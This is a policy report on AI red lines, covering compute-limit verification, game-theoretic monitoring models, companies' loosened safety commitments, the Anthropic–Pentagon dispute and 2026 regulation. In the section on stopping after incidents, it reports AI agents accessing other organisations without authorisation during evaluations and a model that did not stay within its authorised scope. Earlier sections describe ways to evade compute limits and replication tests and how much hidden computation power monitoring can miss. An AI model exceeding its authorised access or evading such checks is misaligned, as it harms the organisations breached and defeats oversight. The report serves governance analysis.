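A developer could technically comply with a limit on training compute by splitting its training into several runs that each stay below the limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes another method, distillation. The developer trains a "teacher" model above the limit, never releases it, and uses it to train a smaller model that stays below the limit and is good enough to sell. The rule therefore has to cover unreleased models and add up all the computing power that went into a product.

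Self-replication is the hardest of the three to define. Any program that can run commands on a computer can copy files, so "able to copy itself" has to mean more than that. It could mean that a system can obtain its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), find a computer to run them on, and keep the copy running without its owner's consent. An inspector would have to test for this in a simulated network. The test result would be the evidence of a breach, so a developer could avoid detection by giving the system poor tools during the test or adding the missing skill afterwards.

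The exception for human approval leaves another gap, because a company could approve all future copies in advance. A rule against actual replication outside the company's own computers would be clearer, but inspectors could discover a breach only after the copies existed.

### Transparency and security

Governments may refuse to admit inspectors even when the inspectors know what to look for. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains this with a model in which one state might arm in secret and another might monitor it. Monitoring must make detection likely enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow.

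Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman argue that it feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the American government, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, whose construction they could monitor through espionage. They did not agree to limit armies and air forces, partly because Britain feared that inspectors would discover its military weaknesses.

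*Dual Use Deception* (2023) applies this trade-off to technologies with both civilian and military uses. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an observer can distinguish the two uses, and how widely the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses are harder to tell apart, and they may see more unrelated secrets when a country uses the technology more widely.

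Military and civilian nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology has few uses. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but inspectors who visit it learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why governments accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. A technology falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" when its military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart and it is built into many other systems. They studied 24 technologies and found almost no agreements in this zone. American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons failed for this reason.

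Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. Military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside, and inspecting their inner workings could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. This fits the nuclear launch red line well, since launch procedures are among a country's most sensitive secrets.

It applies less well to a limit on training. If the same limit covers every training run, an inspector only has to tell training from other work, not military runs from civilian ones. But inspections could still expose secrets, because one data centre may hold military work, customers' data and a company's most valuable models.

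For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating observable behaviour instead of capabilities. They acknowledge that states could then respond only after the damage was done. That might be acceptable for a ban on social scoring, since a government could still stop the practice, but it would be a poor way to control a system that had already spread copies of itself.

### What the draft agreement would monitor

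The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025, relies mainly on controlling chips. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 FLOP. The upper limit is low by current standards, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, was trained with about four times that much compute.

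Member governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather them in monitored facilities where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, together outside these facilities. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia AI chips, cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for verifying AI agreements and divide the work into three tasks: controlling known facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain technically feasible even with a low limit. A few companies control the supply of advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. Finding hidden chips is harder, because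 a smaller site looks more like an ordinary building.

Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI, a research group, has located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It has traced 15.7 million of those chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could presumably find more, but some of the remaining 4.5 million have no known owner.

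The draft's limit of 16 chips is about 600 times smaller than a site that satellites can reliably find. If an H100 performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 of them could reach 10^24 FLOP in just over three weeks, and a site with 10,000 could do it in a little over two days. If the limit were 10^26 FLOP, the larger site would need more than seven months, giving inspectors much more time to find it. But everyone could then legally train far more powerful models, so a limit low enough to be safe may be too low to enforce.

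### Better algorithms and new software

A fixed limit on computing power also allows more capable systems each year, because developers find ways to do more with the same number of operations. Lamberth and Scharre note that the computing power needed to reach a given score on an image recognition test halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. At that rate, developers could build a system within the limit that would have required ten times as much computing power 30 months earlier. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the draft also predicts that models trained at its limit will become more capable. This is one reason the draft would ban research toward superintelligence. It would also ban research that makes violations harder to detect, such as work on training a model across many scattered sites.

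Research is much easier to hide than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The study found that developers had produced around half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100s provide. That is less than half of what the draft would let anyone own without monitoring, and Scher, the draft's lead author, considers clusters this small effectively undetectable.

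Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, sting operations, and automated review of companies' code. Many of the 28 depend on people more than machines. Some features of AI research would help inspectors. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips to test them. Making the research illegal would also deter many researchers. Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls this speculative.

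These advantages may disappear if AI systems take over most of the research. An AI system is far easier to copy and hide than a team of scientists, and inspectors would have fewer people to interview. Scher adds that closely monitoring AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but this helps only with systems that inspectors know about.

Limits on what a system may do are also weakened by software updates, which can turn a permitted system into a forbidden one. Lamberth and Scharre suggest devices that continuously monitor software for changes, or hardware that makes the forbidden function impossible. Both would need further technical work. Continuous monitoring could also cause false alarms, since a country might mistake a rival's harmless update just before a conflict for a breach.

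### The state of verification technology

Researchers are trying to verify how a declared data centre uses its chips without exposing its owner's secrets. Electricity use could help because inspectors can measure it from outside the chip. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden computation this method could miss. In the worst case, power measurements on Nvidia's A100 chips could not rule out hidden computation equal to 116% of the declared capacity, so they set no real limit. An operator who matched the expected energy use could hide at least 41%.

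The undetectable share fell to 5.9% under the tightest conditions, which included letting inspectors re-run the declared work. That is a large improvement, but 5.9% of a data centre with 100,000 H100s would still be 5,900 chips, which could reach the draft agreement's upper limit in about four days.

The newest work, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), uses measurements of the electric current in a single Nvidia H200 chip while it trained models, served them to users and did work unrelated to AI. Some of the training was hidden inside work declared as serving. Inspectors would have to catch this same deception in a data centre with thousands of chips.

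*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording everything that passes between a data centre and the outside world, without either side having to trust the other's processors. Inspectors would still need other methods to check whether the recorded work was permitted, and the recordings would not cover undeclared data centres.

Governments may first use such methods to enforce export controls. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes on-site inspection as established but invasive. A newer, less invasive method measures how long a chip takes to respond to trusted servers in known places, which gives the maximum distance the chip can be from each server. Export controls could serve as a trial for a later treaty, although a treaty's checks would have to work even if a government tried to deceive the inspectors.

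*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that the hardware mechanisms governments could deploy today have limited use for a treaty, and that most of those best suited to one need more research or are still speculative.

### How growing computing power shortens the response

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines how the time available to respond to a breakout changes during an agreement. In the model, two countries pause work on more capable AI for 36 months. The follower is six months behind the leader. Both may continue safety research, and both keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months.

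If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. This is twice its original lag, because 81% of its initial progress came from learning what the leader had already done. As it gets closer, it has less left to learn from the leader and has to rely more on its own slower research. If it waits a year before cheating, it has more chips and needs only 8.61 months. If it waits two years, it needs 5.74 months. The capability gap stays the same while the follower waits, so a government that watched only the gap would not notice that the follower needed less time to close it.

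Detection and response both have to fit into this catch-up time, so the time left to respond shrinks even if inspectors work as fast as before.

Gan then asks whether both countries would voluntarily pay for enough monitoring. In the letters used earlier for the two-player game, each country gets T = 3.2 from an undetected breakout, R = 2.5 from mutual restraint, P = 1 from a race and S = 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. A country caught in time faces a race and gets 1. If m is the average number of findings per month and w is the catch-up time, the chance of catching a breakout in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Restraint pays if

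1 − e^(−mw) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 0.7/2.2 ≈ 0.32

The right-hand side is the same fraction that set the longest safe detection delay in the repeated game. Solving for m gives m ≥ 0.383/w, so a shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring.

Monitoring that produces m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings per month. But m multiplied by the catch-up time in months must also be at least 0.383. Both conditions can hold only if the catch-up time is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. The catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

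| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from restraint after monitoring costs (a race pays 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the monitoring would cost more than either country gains from the agreement.

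If monitoring costs half as much, the shortest workable catch-up time drops to 3.45 months and cooperation lasts through month 31.8. After that, the pause is due to end before a breakout could succeed. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries need a catch-up time of 13.79 months, which they don't have even on the first day, so cooperation never starts. At the original cost, a government that needs two months to restart its programme after detecting a breach can sustain the agreement only until month 10.9.

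Rivals of more equal strength have less time before the follower catches up. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so the two could not start an agreement at the original cost but could at half that cost.

### How much depends on assumed values

The shrinking catch-up time follows from the growth of computing power, but the date of 18.9 months depends on numbers that Gan chose. Gan assumes that each country values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, that a race divides control equally, and that the chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Gan says the values for survival and control are not based on evidence. Gan also assumes the cost of monitoring. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements.

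Another assumption is that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubles every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. If it stops growing, the model's catch-up time stays at 12 months. A cap on chip production could therefore help preserve an agreement, and Koopmanschap and Barten list such a cap among the draft treaty's measures.

Whether an agreement can last also depends on how dangerous a race would be. The risks of 10%, 20% and 40% are lower than those in Gan's own simulation of AI development, where racing at full speed is almost certain to end in catastrophe in the long run, or carries about an 80% risk by the time one country finishes. At the simulated risks, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research then makes a race more survivable, and cooperation becomes possible from month 6.1 to month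 10.4. In a milder simulation, the countries gain less from avoiding a race, and the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

Gan also treats being overtaken as a strategic defeat. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final stage of AI development first. The model therefore fits cases in which even a temporary lead is valuable, perhaps because a country could use it for a cyberattack.

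Gan's most important omission may be the risk that monitoring exposes secrets. Gan counts only the resources monitoring takes, while Coe and Vaynman regard those as negligible and worry about the secrets. A government that counts both would see monitoring as a greater burden, and in Gan's example doubling the cost of monitoring is enough to prevent any agreement.

### Whether detection has to be perfect

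Deterrence requires only a good enough chance of detecting a breach while others can still respond. No inspector will find every hidden chip or small experiment, but that doesn't make verification impossible. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring never has to be perfect. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32% chance of catching a breakout within 12 months is enough, even though inspectors would need 31 months on average to find one.

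This reply is limited because a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. That may be acceptable for a violation that others can survive, but not for one that could give a rival permanent control or cause a catastrophe. To reduce the chance of success to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring at the start. In Gan's example, this would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than 70% for the gain to cover it.

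Imperfect detection is most useful for a high limit on training, because a violator needs many chips for months, which gives inspectors repeated chances to find them. Self-replication has to be detected in the developer's tests, before the system has access to other computers. A breach of the nuclear launch line might leave no time to respond, because a government could change the software in secret and the first visible sign might be a launch. Inspectors can do little to protect that line, so it depends mainly on whether nuclear powers want humans to keep making the launch decision.

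## Red lines of AI companies under commercial pressure

Developers of the most capable AI systems mainly set their own limits on them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI and describes voluntary commitments as the only one operating for these systems, although it has the weakest institutional design of the six. Companies publish most of these commitments and their revisions, so outsiders can check whether a company still rules out what it used to rule out.

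### What the companies promised and what they changed

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Companies there also agreed to allow safety testing before deployment, according to GovAI's *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*. In the strictest clause, the signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. But each company set its own thresholds and judged its own safeguards, and the commitments created no body to check the results. The signatories were supposed to publish their thresholds by February 2025, and several missed the deadline.

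Three of the signatories have since loosened important promises.

| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2018: it would not pursue weapons, or surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | 2025: "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |
| OpenAI | 2023: only models rated "high" risk or below after mitigation "can be developed further" | 2025: if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" |
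| Anthropic | 2023: it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if safety measures fell behind | 2026: no pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor |

Google's promise was the closest to a real red line, because it made no exception for adequate safeguards. The company adopted it after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used Google's AI to analyse drone footage. In February 2025 Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all announced defence work in the previous three months, so its rivals were entering a market that Google had closed to itself. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Human Rights Watch replied that the change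 showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its frontier safety policy, allows the company to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasoned that its own safeguards do less good once such a system is available. It promised to confirm first that the risk had really changed, to announce any adjustment publicly, and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the same revision for quietly dropping a promise to test fine-tuned versions of models.

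The clause that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards in reply to a rival resembles the reservations to the Geneva Protocol, which released a country from the ban on gas if its enemy used gas first. But gas used in reply hurt the country that had used it first, whereas weaker safeguards at OpenAI would remove only some of the rival's commercial advantage and would put most of the added danger on the public.

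Anthropic's change was the most striking, because the company had presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a model for the industry. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It introduced public roadmaps and regular risk reports but ended the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a group that tests AI systems, worried that without clear trigger points the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

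Anthropic's reasoning is partly sound. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves only about a quarter of what a common rule would, so the old promise may have added little safety. A company is also more likely to keep a modest promise than one that could ruin it. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause. The new condition also releases Anthropic from the duty to pause in a close race, which is when companies are under the most pressure to neglect safety.

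All three companies revised their rules in public and gave reasons, but each revision was an erosion in the sense that the rule no longer forbids everything it once did. Anthropic and OpenAI were still signatories of the Seoul commitments, whose strictest clause has no exception for what rivals do.

### A customer that is also a government

Anthropic kept two other limits when the US Defense Department wanted it to drop them. Its Claude models were already in use across the department for intelligence analysis and operational planning, and in July 2025 it was one of four companies to sign contracts with the department worth up to $200 million each. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe the two exceptions Anthropic requested during contract talks. It would not allow Claude to be used in fully autonomous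 weapons, because it did not consider current models reliable enough, or in mass surveillance of Americans, which it regarded as a violation of fundamental rights.

Only the surveillance limit is a red line in the full sense. The limit on weapons depends on how reliable the models are, so Anthropic could lift it for a more reliable model without contradicting itself.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March the defence department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. It did so under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

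Rivals took the work as the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic collapsed. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon at that time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Google would have found such work much harder to accept under its 2018 promise.

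Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in February urging their companies to refuse the same demands. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in, and that this tactic would work only if the companies didn't know where the others stood. This is the logic of an assurance game, in which players cross a line because they expect their rivals to. But the employees could not bind their employers, and both companies later made agreements with the Pentagon.

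Anthropic's restraint limited one supplier more than it limited the government. Britain's ban on slave trading similarly left its sugar planters to compete with rivals who ignored it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, reports that the Pentagon still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had failed.

The contract was a small part of Anthropic's business. The company put its annualised revenue at $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion in May. The full $200 million, if paid in one year, would have been 1.4% of the first figure and 0.4% of the second. Anthropic claims wider losses of billions of dollars in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed this. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude.

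Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, while some users uninstalled ChatGPT in protest at OpenAI's deal. On 19 November, with one of the designations still in force, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing so far, according to Adevărul. Anthropic could afford to refuse this customer, but a company that depended on military contracts might not have survived the same treatment.

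The government could also put pressure on Anthropic by quickly interrupting its sales. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and Anthropic shut off access for all customers until the department lifted the order on 30 June. The public record does not establish a link between the order and the Pentagon dispute.

The two courts reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). She also blocked Hegseth's instruction to contractors. Her ruling let the Pentagon stop buying Claude if it disliked the terms, as Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026), but barred it from punishing Anthropic beyond the contract for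 refusing the Pentagon's demands and criticising it in public.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that it was enough for the government to reasonably fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, and that the law does not require the supplier to have a hostile motive. The government cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought the law requires malicious intent.

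The judges also relied on Anthropic's ability to influence a model that it trains and can update, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. The government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the military version after delivery. Almost every AI developer trains and updates its own models, so the same reasoning could apply to any developer that enforces limits on military use.

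Anthropic asked the full court in October to reconsider the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, 2026). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon can keep removing Anthropic's products from its systems.

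Neither side had backed down by late November. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because it forbade battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he listed are broader than the two exceptions Anthropic described, so the two sides may disagree even about what Anthropic's red lines are.

Anthropic gave up a contract and accepted a long legal fight rather than allow a use it had ruled out. This is the best evidence so far that an AI company can keep a red line under pressure. Days earlier, Anthropic had loosened its promise to pause its research. The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because a pause could have lost Anthropic its position in the industry, a bigger loss than the customers it gave up by refusing.

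### Stopping after something has gone wrong

In the summer of 2026, AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations without anyone deciding that they should. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations since April, and in September it disclosed a fourth case.

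Both companies then paused some of their work. OpenAI describes its August pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic describes its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company | What it stopped | How long, or why |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | one kind of training for its latest models, and its largest planned training run | two weeks for the first; until 28 August for the second |
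| Anthropic, August | outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, September | other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |

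These stops took time and money, but a red line holds only if a company stops because of a rule it had already accepted. OpenAI had such a rule for models with critical cyber capabilities. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached that level, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that the model had reached the critical level. Two days later it began releasing the model, with safeguards that made the public version refuse advanced cyber requests. The rule delayed some work and acted as a threshold for stronger safeguards, but it did not keep the model off the market.

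The training pauses look more like reactions to incidents. Each company decided what to stop after the incident and judged for itself when it was safe to resume. Detection was also late. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible, and Anthropic disclosed its first breach about three months after it happened. Still, both companies reported the events and changed their work, as a developer should if it takes a limit on its systems' behaviour seriously.

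OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence that a company's red lines can hold under commercial pressure. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) appeared six days after Anthropic had released a new model and two days before Google announced one. OpenAI gave up a product because of its own tests while its rivals moved ahead. But an agent that exceeds its authority is also a bad product, and OpenAI was already facing a Senate investigation over the Hugging Face breach. Fear of liability and lost customers may have been enough to stop the release. A harder test would be a model that customers wanted and the law allowed, with only the company's own rule keeping it off the market.

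In September Dario Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI was following a rival's safer choice, whereas rivals in the experiment on falling behind copied each other's unsafe ones. Embedded evaluators could reveal breaches sooner, which seems valuable based on the models of competition between labs. But evaluators alone don't prohibit anything, and their effect depends on whether they can report a breach to a regulator or the public without the company's permission.

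### Instruments that cover several companies

A market-wide rule would remove much of the companies' stated reason for loosening their promises. Governments and companies have produced several candidates for such a rule.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Main content | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord, September 2026 | six American companies | safety controls and audits | none |
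| Paris declaration, November 2026 | nine companies and nine governments | disclosure, evaluation, shutdown mechanisms | none |
| EU AI Act, prohibited practices | companies and public bodies using AI in the EU | bans on certain uses | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | developers that supply the EU market | evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
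| California's SB 53 | large frontier developers | published safety framework, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | large frontier developers | much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy, 2025 | anyone offering therapy in the state | ban on therapy by AI | $10,000 per violation |

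Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, the accord has four layers: internal controls that monitor what a model can do, a team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies do not have to publish the audit results. They wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later.

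Gan also estimates how much the audits could achieve if they led companies to do more safety research. In the model, if each company raised the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would also put more into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on capability research as well, it would fall to about 4%. These figures rest on the same uncertain assumptions as Gan's other results, and are less reliable than the general finding that companies have a reason to go faster when they feel safer.

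The Paris text, which President Macron's government brokered, has a different group of signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including those of France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both the Paris text and the Accord.

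The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also committed to mechanisms that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use. This comes close to one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on systems that people cannot shut down immediately, but the developers did not agree on when they must use these mechanisms. The French Center for AI Safety, one of the groups behind the Global Call, complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power. The declaration sets no shared risk limits, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* adds that it is not yet clear how signatories will enforce it.

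The EU AI Act prohibits some uses of AI outright, with substantial penalties. Since February 2025 it has banned social scoring, some kinds of manipulation, and the untargeted collection of facial images from the internet, among other uses. An amendment bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images from December 2026. Companies can't avoid the bans by moving their headquarters, because the Act also covers foreign firms that serve the European market. But frontier developers earn little from these practices, so the bans are weak evidence of whether a red line could hold when crossing it would be very profitable. The Act also exempts military and national security uses, which were the subject of Anthropic's dispute.

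The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate and reduce serious risks, but it does not ban any particular capability. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The power to withdraw a model could make a developer's risk threshold enforceable, if the Commission were willing to remove a product that many European businesses use.

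California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can fine those that don't. But each developer decides most of what its framework contains, and can loosen it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore makes it harder for a company to break a promise secretly, but the company can still withdraw the promise openly. The law may even encourage companies to promise less, because each added promise is another they could be fined for breaking.

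The fines are also small for a frontier developer. At the revenue Anthropic reported in May, $1 million was about 11 minutes of sales, while 3% of a year's sales would have been $1.4 billion. A company deciding whether to delay a valuable model would hardly notice a $1 million fine but would have to take a $1.4 billion fine seriously.

New York's legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have gone further, forbidding developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's. Illinois bans therapy by AI outright, but that ban covers only one use. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so companies cannot be sure how long these rules will last.

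None of these instruments sets a limit on frontier capabilities that every serious competitor must obey. The legal bans cover narrow uses, and the rules on the most capable models require care and disclosure.

### Why companies cannot simply agree among themselves

The companies could write a common rule without waiting for governments, but competition law makes this risky. American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering their benefits. They judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

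An agreement between AI companies to pause looks suspect under antitrust law, because competitors would jointly hold back a product that customers want. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists such output restrictions among the main legal concerns, along with price fixing, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information. A company can pause alone with little legal risk, but the risk grows when it asks its rivals to make the same promise.

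Even companies that would win in court may avoid cooperating on safety for fear of an investigation. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators to clarify what safety coordination the law permits. That year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, so companies had even less official advice.

Some forms of cooperation carry more antitrust risk than others. Felstead lists options ranging from shared safety tests and incident reports to an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. Gan notes that the Justice Department already applies the rule of reason to qualifying research ventures and technical standards. Joint testing is therefore more likely to be lawful than a joint limit on the pace of development. Even so, the law firm Crowell & Moring has warned that the Accord signatories' plan to meet regularly to set standards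 may raise antitrust concerns.

Competition law scrutinizes agreements between rivals for good reason. A few dominant companies could call a delay a safety measure and use it to keep selling old models at high prices, or write standards that new competitors cannot afford to meet. Gan acknowledges that an antitrust exemption could be harmful even if there is a good case for a common rule. Felstead proposes narrow legal protection for safety cooperation and clearer guidance from regulators, while keeping the core principles of competition law.

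A law that imposes the same limit on every developer avoids most of this problem, because the companies do not have to agree with each other. They can also lobby for such a law together, since American law generally protects competitors who jointly petition the government.

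## AI red lines between rival states

Nobody can impose a red line on both the United States and China the way a government can impose the same limit on every AI company in its market. A red line that binds both countries has to come from their own agreement, and each has to believe the other will keep it.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping reached the first understanding in Lima in November 2024. The White House wrote that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary echoed this, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Official talks on nuclear arms had already stalled, and it was unclear whether the statement would lead to further steps.

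In September 2026 Xi Jinping and Donald Trump agreed in Washington to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American and Chinese accounts differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, and claims that both leaders agreed to adopt the term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses only "artificial intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said it respected the American wording, which falls short of agreeing to use it.

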